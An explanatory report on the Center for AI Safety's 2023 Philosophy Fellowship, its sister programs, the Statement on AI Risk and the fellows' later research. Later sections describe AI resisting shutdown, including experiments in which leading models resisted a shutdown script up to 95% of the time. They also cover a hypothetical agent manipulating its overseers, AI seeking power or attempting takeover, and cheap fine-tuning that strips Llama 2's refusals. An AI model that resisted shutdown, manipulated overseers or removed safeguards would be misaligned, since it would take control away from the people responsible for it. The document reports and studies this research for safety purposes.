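# The Center for AI Safety Philosophy Fellowship: its place in CAIS's field-building and its influence

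## 2022 to 2023: how the fellowship fitted into CAIS's work

The CAIS Philosophy Fellowship was a research program for academic philosophers who wanted to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran it once, from January to August 2023, with about a dozen fellows. During those months CAIS also lent computing power to machine-learning researchers, taught an online course and published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about human extinction that heads of government later quoted.

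Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate from Berkeley, founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang in 2022. In its early *About Us*, CAIS counted fourteen employees and collaborators, who were running a workshop at NeurIPS (one of the main machine-learning conferences), an online course and several competitions alongside their own experiments.

Looking back on 2023, the Center for AI Safety (2023) divided its work into research, field-building and advocacy. Field-building means enlarging or equipping a research field, for example by paying researchers' salaries or lending them equipment, rather than doing the research itself. The organisation's *CAIS Field Building* describes the aim as supporting people already in the field while making it easier for others to enter.

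The fellowship was a field-building program for conceptual AI safety research, which clarifies the concepts and arguments about AI risk without experiments on models. An experimenter can measure how often a model ignores an instruction to stop, but someone still has to work out what should count as resisting shutdown and whether a capable system would have any reason to resist. The introduction to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of the fellows' drafts, describes conceptual researchers as trying to orient the rest of the field while working on problems that are hard even to define.

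### The design of the fellowship

*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) invited applications on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 September 2022. Two weeks earlier, CAIS had advertised the fellowship on PhilJobs, a job board for philosophers, under the title *Research Fellow*, with fuller terms. Applicants had to have a doctorate in philosophy or be studying for one. CAIS encouraged professors to apply and required no experience with AI.

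Each fellow would receive a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing, and CAIS would also cover student fees, travel, and daily lunch and dinner. The grant and housing money came to $80,000 for seven months, or about $137,000 a year, well above what a philosophy postdoc usually pays. The foundation Open Philanthropy supported the program through a $1,433,000 grant that also went towards a workshop and competition prizes.

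CAIS extended its deadline to 7 October to suit the philosophy job market and offered selected candidates a paid visit to San Francisco in November. The program was to run from 9 January to 4 August. CAIS advertised eight vacancies in a community of 8 to 15 fellows.

Fellows were to work full time. A doctoral student asked in the comments on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* whether fellows could continue their existing research. Zhang answered that they could continue projects that fitted the program but would have to do unrelated work in their free time. This made the fellowship difficult for a philosopher partway through a dissertation, and the same student doubted that they could be away for seven months that year. Zhang also said that CAIS would be excited to repeat the program if the first round went well. CAIS never ran a second cohort, though it has since advertised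 a three-month AI and Society Fellowship on its home page.

CAIS set out its reasoning in three steps in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*. A philosopher finds unclear concepts in the safety literature, examines them using conceptual analysis and the relevant philosophical literature, and publishes the result so that researchers and decision-makers can reassess which risks are urgent and what to do about them. Corrigibility, the readiness of an AI system to accept correction, was one of the fellows' topics and shows how this might work. Engineers use the word loosely, so a philosopher might ask what preferences an agent would need in order to accept correction without becoming useless. Engineers could then use the answer, if there is one, to decide which designs are worth trying.

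Analytic philosophers routinely do the first two steps. The third is the weak point, since it depends on engineers and officials reading philosophy and acting on it. CAIS made some provision for this by including four machine-learning researchers among the thirteen guest speakers: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and David Krueger of Cambridge. The other nine were philosophers and ethicists, including Shelly Kagan and L.A. Paul of Yale and Hilary Greaves of Oxford. The fellows also obtained $50,000 for a workshop to bring technical and conceptual researchers together.

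CAIS cited Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers, whom it credited with helping to develop AI safety, as evidence that philosophers could contribute. All three had come to the subject without a CAIS fellowship, so their example is better evidence that philosophers are useful to the field than that they need a program to enter it.

CAIS also did not ask applicants to accept its view of the danger. Its sample research questions included whether the existing concepts and arguments about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) had substantial flaws.

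### The fellowship beside the other programs

The table compares the fellowship with CAIS's three better-known efforts of the period.

| Effort | Audience | Shortage it addressed | Scale | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy Fellowship | Philosophers, from doctoral students to professors | Clear concepts and arguments | About a dozen people, full time for seven months | 21 papers, plus workshops and a journal special issue |
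| Compute cluster | Machine-learning researchers, chiefly professors and their groups | Processors for large models | About 200 users on 63 projects by November 2023 | 32 papers and a favourable user survey |
| Introduction to ML Safety | Students and engineers who already knew deep learning | Training in empirical safety research | About 100 people in two part-time cohorts in 2023 | Number of participants |
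| Statement on AI Risk | Governments, the press and experts reluctant to speak | Open acknowledgement of extinction risk | More than 350 signers at launch, over 700 later | Press coverage and quotation by political leaders |

A smaller event resembled the fellowship more closely than any of these three did. In 2023 CAIS hosted a three-day workshop on AI safety and the law for 20 law scholars, policy researchers and policymakers, several of whom later set up a consortium of legal academics. Like the fellowship, the workshop was a bet that a neighbouring discipline had something to offer, but it took far less of each participant's time.

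CAIS opened a compute cluster in February 2023, a month after the fellows arrived. Safety researchers often need to run or train large models, which takes many specialised chips working together, and academics can seldom afford these. CAIS lent the chips free of charge and supplied staff to help. One group used them to show that a few hundred dollars of further training could cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 model refused harmful instructions to below 1%. Another found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A.

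CAIS surveyed the cluster's users and reported in its 2023 review that 70% of the labs that responded said they could not have done their project at its current scope without the cluster. The other 30% said it had significantly sped up their work. These figures should be discounted somewhat, because CAIS didn't report how many labs it asked or how many answered, and the respondents were getting expensive computing for free and had every reason to want it to continue. Still, the survey asked what the labs could have done without the cluster, and they were best placed to answer because they know whether they have other machines to use. For the fellowship, the same review only lists outputs.

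The cluster later became harder to get into. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, it has 256 Nvidia A100 processors and takes new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. CAIS explained on an application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, that it was reserving places primarily for professors because capacity was limited, and that it had temporarily stopped taking applications.

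Hendrycks spent about eight months building Introduction to ML Safety, a course that CAIS released in 2022 for people who already knew some machine learning. It reviews deep learning and then introduces hazard analysis, which is borrowed from industries such as aviation. It goes on to cover robustness (acceptable behaviour under abnormal or hostile conditions), monitoring (spotting hazards early, including functions that someone has hidden in a model) and alignment, which here means reducing the hazards that arise when a model pursues the wrong goals. The course ends with the use of AI to improve institutions and with existential risk. Hendrycks left out safety research that had no empirical machine-learning component, and the fellowship covered much of that research.

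CAIS first tried the material on a large group in the summer of 2022, in a ten-week program called ML Safety Scholars, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside, the project manager, reported that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Some left for family or health reasons, some because they had underestimated the workload, and eight after plagiarising. Of the graduates, 44 said the program had made them consider AI safety more important, and one said it had made them consider it less important.

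Only graduates filled in the survey, and 90% of them had had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety before they started, so the effect on opinion may not be as strong as it looks. Woodside acknowledged the bias towards graduates and wrote that later surveys of what the students were doing would be the real test.

An abridged eight-week version followed in the autumn of 2022, and CAIS ran two more cohorts while the fellows were in residence. The first, *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, ran from 20 February to 21 April. The second, *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, ran from 12 June to 14 August and offered eligible students $500 for finishing. It took 5 to 10 hours a week, or 40 to 80 hours in all, while a full-time philosophy fellow worked about 1,200 hours. The course introduced many people to the field, whereas the fellowship paid a few people to work in it long enough to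 write papers.

CAIS's later teaching moved towards a general audience. It built a non-technical course around a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which draws on philosophy alongside other fields such as safety engineering and economics, and it now says it has trained more than 1,000 people. It has also produced an introductory course with the online teaching company Coursera.

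### The Statement on AI Risk

The idea for the Statement came from David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist and one of the fellowship's guest speakers. An open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments had appeared in March 2023. Krueger proposed a single sentence instead of another long letter because he thought more people could agree to it. CAIS published the Statement on 30 May. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing did not commit them to any probability, date or policy.

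In the text accompanying its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The list of signatories was meant to help by creating common knowledge. Experts who were privately worried would see that many others were worried too, and that they knew this about one another.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both signed the AI extinction statement, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, counted more than 350 signers the day after publication. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS said it had confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

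Some critics, including people at Human Rights Watch, objected almost at once that warnings about speculative future dangers distracted from the known risks of AI. Others saw self-interest in a warning from executives who were still building the technology. Hendrycks argued that societies can manage several risks at the same time.

Political leaders quickly commented on the Statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully", as reported in STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Hayward described British policy at the time as "keenly light touch". The White House press secretary, asked about the Statement, said that the risks of AI had to be mitigated before anyone could seize its opportunities.

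On 13 September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, read the Statement in full to the European Parliament. She then called for an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Statement in a speech at the Royal Society in London while announcing a British AI safety institute (The Independent, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics*, 2023).

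CAIS concluded that the Statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the United States and Britain. The quotations show only that leaders found it useful. Von der Leyen used it to urge quick adoption of an AI law that the Commission had already proposed. The evidence of influence is stronger for Britain, where policy changed between May and October, but by then CAIS was also contributing in other ways. *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall* named CAIS as a partner of the government's AI taskforce, which CAIS advised on the scientific side of the AI Safety Summit.

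In its 2023 review, CAIS listed the Statement under advocacy and listed the fellowship, the cluster and the course under field-building. Its field-building page, however, includes both the Statement and the fellowship among past projects. Advocacy is the more natural label for the Statement, because the results CAIS claimed for it concern governments and newspapers. But the Statement could also count as field-building, since making it respectable to worry about extinction may make it easier for academics to work on the subject.

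### What linked the fellowship and the Statement

At least four fellows, about a third of the cohort, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). A copy archived on 31 May lists Simon Goldstein, N. G. Laskowski, Nathaniel Sharadin and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini under their university titles, with no mention of the fellowship. It also lists five of the guest speakers: Railton, Krakovna, Krueger, Steinhardt and Shah. Greaves is on a later version of the list.

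This overlap can be explained without giving the fellowship any part in producing the Statement, because CAIS drew on one circle of acquaintances for several projects. The fellows were working with CAIS when it was collecting names, so they were easy to ask. David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett, William MacAskill and Toby Ord also signed within a day of publication, though none of them was a fellow or a guest speaker. Some of the connections were older than the fellowship, since Krakovna and Krueger had both spoken to the ML Safety Scholars in the summer of 2022. Krueger also spoke to the fellows, came up with the idea for the Statement, and was an author of research done on the cluster.

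The signers affirmed that extinction from AI was a danger worth the world's attention, while CAIS invited the fellows to ask whether it was a danger at all and, if so, how it would come about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who were both fellows and signers, were still examining the question in August 2023, when they published an article arguing that language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

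The fellows' media appearances are the other possible link to the Statement. Goldstein was on the Australian broadcaster SBS on 31 May, the day after the Statement came out. Sharadin was on BBC radio on 1 June and on Bloomberg's London radio station on 6 June. Both had signed the Statement, and a producer looking for a philosopher that week may well have wanted to ask about extinction. But CAIS's log of the fellows' news lists only the outlet, the date and, in two cases, the minute at which the interview begins. Because it doesn't give the subject of any of the three broadcasts, a connection with the Statement is only a reasonable guess.

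The titles of the opinion pieces suggest subjects other than the Statement. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 8 June, Sharadin argued against the public release of most AI research, and a month later he made a case in the *Hong Kong Free Press* for Hong Kong as a leader in reducing the dangers of AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had written for Australia's ABC News about the ethics and safety of generative agents on 27 April, more than a month before the Statement, so it was not what started the fellows writing for the public. The piece closest to the Statement is a *Boston Globe* article of 14 July, in which Kirk-Giannini and another fellow, Jacqueline Harding, said they were worried about both the future of AI and its present. Critics had attacked the Statement over the relative importance of present and future risks six weeks earlier, though by July many people were arguing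 about it.

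## 2023 to 2026: what the fellows did next

Twelve philosophers took part in the fellowship: Mitchell Barrington, William D'Alessandro, J. Dmitri Gallow, Simon Goldstein, Jacqueline Harding, Frank Hong, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, N. G. Laskowski, Harry Lloyd, Robert Long, Nathaniel Sharadin and Elliott Thornley. AI was a main research subject afterwards for at least five of them: Goldstein, Harding, Long, Sharadin and Thornley. Harding and Long already worked on AI or closely related topics, so the strongest evidence that the fellowship changed anyone's career comes from Goldstein, Sharadin and Thornley.

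Lloyd does not appear in CAIS's log of the fellows' news, but he has a fellow's profile (*Harry Lloyd*, Center for AI Safety) and wrote a paper on language models and biological risk with D'Alessandro and Sharadin.

The table follows the nine fellows whose later work is easiest to compare with what they did before.

| Fellow | Post and field on joining | Later post | AI in later research |
|---|---|---|---|
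| D'Alessandro | Postdoc in Munich; philosophy of science and mathematics | Postdoc at Oxford | Shares his time with his earlier field |
| Gallow | Dianoia Institute, Australian Catholic University; causation, chance and rational choice | Associate professor, University of Southern California | A side interest |
| Goldstein | Associate professor, Dianoia Institute; philosophical logic | Associate professor, University of Hong Kong | Main subject |
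| Harding | Doctoral student, Stanford; AI interpretability and cognitive science | Doctoral student, Stanford, due to finish in 2026 | Main subject |
| Hong | New PhD, University of Southern California | Postdoc, University of Hong Kong | One of four specialisms |
| Laskowski | Assistant professor, California State University, Long Beach; metaethics | Assistant professor, University of Maryland | Secondary subject |
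| Long | New PhD, New York University; AI sentience | Executive director, Eleos AI | Main subject |
| Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong; epistemology and value theory | Same post | Main subject |
| Thornley | New doctorate, Oxford; population ethics | Postdoc at MIT | Main subject |

Of the remaining three, Barrington and Lloyd were doctoral students at Michigan and Yale, and Kirk-Giannini was an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Mitchell Barrington*, Barrington was studying how to train absolute constraints into AI agents. Kirk-Giannini worked on AI wellbeing and on conflict between future AI systems. Because the fellowship was paying them to do this work, it is weak evidence of a lasting change in their research.

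### Philosophers who kept their old subjects

Laskowski moved from Long Beach to Maryland in 2023, the year of the fellowship. CAIS should not be credited with the job, because he already had an established career in metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether any are true, and Long Beach had recommended him for early promotion that spring because of it. The *Curriculum Vitae* of Laskowski (2024) still lists moral philosophy as his specialism and puts AI ethics and safety under areas of competence, a secondary heading. He did continue some of the fellowship work. According to the MINT Lab's *Nick Laskowski*, he began projects at CAIS on language models in psychological research and on honest AI, and he has since thought about whether a machine could have a moral conscience.

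D'Alessandro went to Oxford on a Marie Curie fellowship, a European research award. The Center for AI Safety's *Bill D'Alessandro* describes the Oxford post as still to come, so he had secured it before he left CAIS. At Oxford he worked on AI risk as well as on explanation, proof and models in science. He was interested in the long-run future before CAIS selected him. In the summer of 2022 he taught a course in Munich on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, according to a University of Oxford profile.

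J. Dmitri Gallow's research focus has changed least. On his USC Dornsife page, he says he spends most of his time on "causation, chance, credence, and choice", and AI comes near the end of a long list of related interests. Critics of AI risk arguments still cite a draft he wrote at CAIS on whether AI agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power, so a fellow could evidently contribute to the field without staying in it.

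### Three fellows in Hong Kong

Goldstein, Hong and Sharadin all joined the University of Hong Kong's AI&Humanity-Lab, which studies how AI affects people, mostly from a philosophical angle. The lab's *People* page lists Goldstein and Sharadin as principal investigators, Hong as a postdoctoral fellow, and CAIS as an external affiliate.

The philosopher Herman Cappelen, rather than CAIS, founded the lab that a quarter of the cohort joined, and he writes in *Philosophy of AI* that the money was a major grant from the university. Sharadin already taught in Hong Kong when he became a fellow. Hong had his postdoc lined up before he finished at CAIS, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Frank Hong*. Goldstein already knew the city, having worked at Lingnan, another Hong Kong university, earlier in his career.

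CAIS may still have helped by putting the three of them together for seven months. Sharadin was an obvious link between CAIS and Hong Kong. In July 2023, while still a fellow, he was organising a March 2024 workshop at the lab on benchmarks for AI systems. He is also on the staff of a master's degree in AI, ethics and society that Cappelen directs. A program that brings future colleagues together can affect who hires whom, but the university paid for these posts and probably would have filled them with other philosophers of AI if CAIS had never existed.

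### Long and Eleos AI

Long is the only fellow known to have left for a nonprofit. He had worked on AI sentience before the fellowship and, while finishing his doctorate, had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks (the Center for AI Safety's *Robert Long*). In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long asked donors for $12,000, five weeks' salary, to plan research on AI consciousness and carry out some of it, and he received the full amount.

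Robert Long then co-founded an organisation to evaluate AI systems for consciousness, sentience and agency (Roots of Progress, *Robert Long*). By March 2026 he was executive director of Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems and whether they are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally (Daily Nous, *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)*, 2026). Patrick Butlin, another philosopher, works there on AI consciousness and agency.

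Eleos is probably the most visible institution that any fellow has built, but it is weak evidence for the fellowship's effect, because Long worked on the same subject before and after it. That subject, whether people might harm AI systems, also isn't quite what CAIS was paying for, since it set up the fellowship out of concern that AI might harm people.

### Would they have moved to AI anyway?

Goldstein and Gallow both came to CAIS from the Dianoia Institute, and both changed employers because the Australian Catholic University disbanded it. Leiter Reports' *Goldstein from Dianoia/ACU to Hong Kong* announced that Goldstein would start in Hong Kong in January 2024 and described the institute as "soon-to-be-disbanded". The closure doesn't explain why only one of them changed subject.

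Goldstein wrote his dissertation on dynamic semantics, a theory of how sentences change what a conversation takes for granted. He is now a senior visiting scholar at Forethought, a research nonprofit. According to Forethought's page *Simon Goldstein*, he studies the best economic and legal institutions for a future with advanced AI, including whether AI systems should have rights. The fellowship gave him and Gallow the same time, pay and colleagues, so the difference in what they did next came from the two philosophers themselves or from the opportunities they had afterwards.

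Thornley is the clearest example of a fellow who changed direction, because he described the change himself. In a forum profile under the initials EJT, written after he had left CAIS for a postdoc at Oxford, he said that his work so far had mostly been about the moral importance of future generations and would mostly be about AI from then on. Even so, the change was not large. Before 2023 he had published on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, and he had a paper forthcoming with Carl Shulman on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, according to a University of Oxford profile. Philosophers who work on future generations often end up thinking about extinction, which can easily lead them to work on AI.

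The fellows applied by early October 2022, almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they were not following the surge of interest that came with it. Because they already wanted to spend seven months on AI safety, CAIS probably gave them the time to turn their interest into papers rather than creating that interest. Without the money, those who stayed with AI might still have moved into the field, but more slowly, especially once universities began hiring in the area.

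Many philosophers moved into AI work without the fellowship. Daily Nous named four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind in its March 2026 list, and none of the nine had been a fellow. The list is informal and incomplete, and it doesn't record how many of them had other AI safety funding. A reasonable guess is that CAIS brought forward the moves of Goldstein and Thornley, and perhaps Sharadin's, by a year or two, with a smaller chance that one of them would never have moved without the fellowship.

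### Thornley and the shutdown problem

Thornley's work on the shutdown problem comes closest to what CAIS hoped for. It started as decision theory and led to experiments on trained agents. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem hard, since a machine that does nothing can easily meet the first two.

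CAIS announced the first draft on 24 October 2023, less than three months after the fellowship ended. Thornley had laid the groundwork during the fellowship with a February draft on whether rational agents must have preferences as coherent as economists assume. He also entered a solution to the shutdown problem in the AI Alignment Awards, a prize contest, so CAIS was not the only organization encouraging him to work on the problem.

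The draft contains three theorems. The first covers an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, block it or press it. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving it alone is worth 6 on average. Blocking it cuts the chance of shutdown to 10% and is worth 9.2. If the values are swapped, pressing the button, which raises the chance of shutdown to 90%, is worth 9.2. An agent that prefers one outcome to the other will therefore interfere.

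Thornley proves this from six conditions, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Five concern consistent choice and planning. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The sixth is that the agent judges tampering with the button only by its consequences. Together, the three theorems suggest that agents meeting conditions like these will often interfere even when they must give something up to do so.

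In February 2024 Thornley suggested, in a second piece, *The Shutdown Problem*, leaving the agent's preferences incomplete, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor values them equally. If the agent instead valued carrying on and shutting down exactly equally, one extra unit of reward for carrying on would break the tie, and the agent would start blocking the button again.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, develops this into a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown, and its length is the time until then. Take an agent that collects coins and can shut down either early or late:

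- Between 5 coins with an early shutdown and 3 coins with an early shutdown, it prefers 5.
- Between 5 coins with an early shutdown and 4 coins with a late one, it has no preference.
- Between 3 coins with an early shutdown and 4 coins with a late one, it also has no preference.

The agent doesn't rank outcomes of different lengths, and adding a coin to one side doesn't change that. This can't be ordinary indifference, because if 5 early coins were exactly as good as 4 late ones, and 4 late ones exactly as good as 3 early ones, then 5 early coins would be no better than 3 early ones.

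Real agents are seldom certain what their choices will lead to, so Thornley also had to show how such an agent would behave when it was unsure how long it would run. He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a condition he calls Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies it maximises expected utility but ignores the probability of running for each length of time. Suppose that leaving the shutdown button alone gives a 50% chance of an early shutdown, and that the agent gets 2 coins if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late. Blocking the button costs one coin either way but cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. An ordinary maximiser blocks the button, because that raises its average from 6 coins to 8.2. A Neutrality+ agent leaves the button alone, because it gets one more coin that way whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley thinks such an agent would be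 useful because it would still work to get 11 coins instead of 10.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*, Thornley compares this to how a person would behave if they were certain they couldn't affect their chance of dying at each moment.

#### The training experiments

Thornley and several co-authors published their first experiments in July 2024 in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They put simple agents in gridworlds, small maps of squares where the agents could collect coins and reach a button that delayed their shutdown. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, which made them more likely to repeat actions that had earned a reward.

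The new element was the reward, which depended on what share of the coins available before shutdown the agent collected. A longer run therefore did not automatically earn more. The reward also shrank when the agent kept choosing the same length over a series of attempts. The best strategy was to vary the length and collect coins efficiently each time. The researchers took this variation as the sign that the agent had no preference between lengths, reasoning that an agent that preferred long runs would choose them every time.

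The agents learned to do both. This shows that the reward function can produce the intended behaviour, though agents on a small grid have no plans, know nothing about their designers and cannot deceive them. In April 2026 Carissa Cullen, Harry Garland and four colleagues, including Thornley, extended the work to large language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice in RL Agents and LLMs*. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper about turning any record of an AI agent's work into a test of how the agent responds to shutdown, cites the April paper and another that Goldstein began at CAIS. Citations are a modest form of influence, but these come from other researchers who run experiments on AI systems, a group CAIS had hoped philosophers would reach.

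#### The cost of a neutral agent

The main objection is that agents of this kind may not be useful enough. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning the performance developers must give up for safety. The gridworlds illustrate one possible source of this loss, since an agent that picks at random how long to run will sometimes shut down early and leave coins uncollected.

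Thornley's argument that these agents would be useful depends on moving from certain outcomes to uncertain ones. A reader worried that the agents would try to get themselves shut down. Thornley replied that advanced agents will be choosing between lotteries, and that a neutral agent will not use resources to make shutdown at one time likelier than at another. Random choices on a grid would then be a feature of the agent's training that does not carry over to its work. The argument is sound if the agent meets the other conditions in the proof. But varied choices on a grid are no evidence that it does, so experiments would have to test those conditions separately.

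Another reader asked whether such an agent might manipulate the people in charge of it. Thornley answered that the agent would not put extra effort into being subtle, because easy, obvious manipulation would serve it at least as well no matter when it was shut down. People could then notice the manipulation and shut the agent down. This reply is less reassuring than the first, because it relies on people noticing in time.

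Thorstad also doubts that the tax is justified. An AI system might prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, much as a dog wants to eat what it has found on the pavement but drops it when its owner says so. The evidence from existing models is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to comply, o3 resisted 2% of the time and GPT-5 0%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down.

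Thorstad takes these results to mean that unclear instructions and one model caused most of the trouble. That is a fair reading, but all three models date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them. The shutdown problem was always mainly about systems that could plan around an instruction, and a maths quiz with a shutdown script cannot settle how such systems would behave.

Thornley has also begun work on a second safeguard, which would not require the agent to be neutral about shutdown. In June 2026, he and the philosopher William MacAskill published an article on risk-averse AIs. An AI with bad goals would risk failure if it tried to seize power, so a risk-averse one might settle for less. Thornley draws on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which implies that an agent even slightly risk-averse when the stakes are small must be extremely risk-averse when they are large.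 Developers might therefore be able to train an agent that takes the risks ordinary work requires but is far too risk-averse to attempt a takeover.

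## 2023 to 2026: the growth of philosophical publishing on AI safety

Before 2023, philosophers had written fairly little about AI safety in leading philosophy journals. The best-known philosophical work was a book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and researchers outside philosophy departments wrote much of the rest. For example, *Instrumental Divergence*, an article Gallow began as a fellow, cites ten works on the goals and dangers of advanced AI. They include books, conference papers, an unpublished report and a magazine column, but no article from a philosophy journal.

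Philosophers had some places to publish. The journal *Philosophies* planned a special issue on *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, with submissions closing in December 2021. Its guest editor wanted papers on the control of superintelligent systems as well as on bias and fairness.

### The special issue

On 20 June 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) advertised a call for papers for an issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. The journal is one of the main ones in analytic philosophy. Kirk-Giannini, who was still a fellow, and Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, edited the issue. Submissions were due by 1 November, and by December the journal had received more than 30 papers, according to CAIS's review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023). The issue came out in print in July 2025, though some articles had been online since 2024.

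The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 articles, totaling 584 pages, in that issue of the journal. All of them concern AI, so they almost certainly all belong to the special issue. Nine fellows were each first author of one article. Kirk-Giannini and Harding, both fellows, wrote one of these nine together, so ten of the twelve fellows contributed. The table sorts the articles by their main subject.

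| Subject | By fellows | By others |
|---|---|---|
| Whether and how AI could cause a catastrophe | 2 | 5 |
| Which values AI should follow | 2 | 4 |
| Shutting AI down | 2 | 1 |
| The welfare of AI, and AI as a replacement for humanity | 2 | 0 |
| Deception and lie detection | 0 | 2 |
| Bias, and what counts as AI safety | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 13 |

The fellows had drafted three of their articles before the call went out: D'Alessandro's on moral rules for AI, Goldstein's on AI that wants to be shut down, and Gallow's. Thornley's on the shutdown problem followed in October. The fellowship therefore supplied a good part of the issue and one of its editors.

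This closeness makes acceptance weaker evidence of quality than it normally is at such a journal. Gallow thanks both editors for their comments on his article, and Kirk-Giannini was an author in his own issue. But the editors also published people who disagreed with them. David Thorstad argued against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are vastly more intelligent than people. He said its assumptions about growth have too little support. Maarten Boudry's article disputed Hendrycks's own argument that natural selection among AI systems will tend to make them selfish.

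### Gallow on whether AI would seek power

Gallow challenged an argument in Bostrom's book. Bostrom holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival, better technology and more resources (the instrumental convergence thesis). Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could use more resources for its computers, including the matter in human bodies. Bostrom concludes that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence.

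Gallow points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Power might likewise be useful to an AI without being worth pursuing. Bostrom's conclusion depends on what an AI would do, so Gallow tests the claim that an AI would pursue power.

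He takes the orthogonality thesis at its word and treats the AI's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Each possible outcome W gets a number, D(W), for how well it satisfies the AI. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, but Gallow makes three assumptions about them:

- No outcome has a higher expected score than any other.
- A score is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it.
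- Learning the score of one outcome gives no information about the others.

The AI then chooses the act A with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(W) × D(W) over all outcomes W, where P(W) is the probability of W if the AI does A.

Given any two acts, such an AI is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is seizing resources and the other is dancing.

With three or more acts, there is a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve. If an act is certain to lead to one outcome, its expected utility varies as widely as a single score. If it could lead to any of four outcomes, each with a 25% chance, its expected utility varies only half as widely, because good and bad scores partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of the three or more available, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's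 example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%, so the bias can be modest. He also proves that each act has at least a 25% chance of being chosen when there are three acts, and at least a 12.5% chance when there are four, as long as the AI might care which act it performs as well as what follows.

A preference for leaving less to chance doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. It may even count against self-improvement, since an AI can't easily predict what it will do once it is more intelligent.

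Gallow finds two more biases when the AI makes a series of choices. One is towards keeping its present desires, which supports Bostrom. Suppose the AI can either choose between prizes *a* and *b* with its present desires, or first adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

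The other bias is towards choices that lead to further choices. If an AI is offered five prizes, one per day, in a game that ends when it takes one, the first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it waits four times out of five. Gallow shows that this bias can conflict with a drive to stay alive and keep options open, though the two look alike in this game. If the AI must choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if it survives, returns it to the same choice, the bias favours playing roulette.

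In any case, one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either. Gallow concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view.

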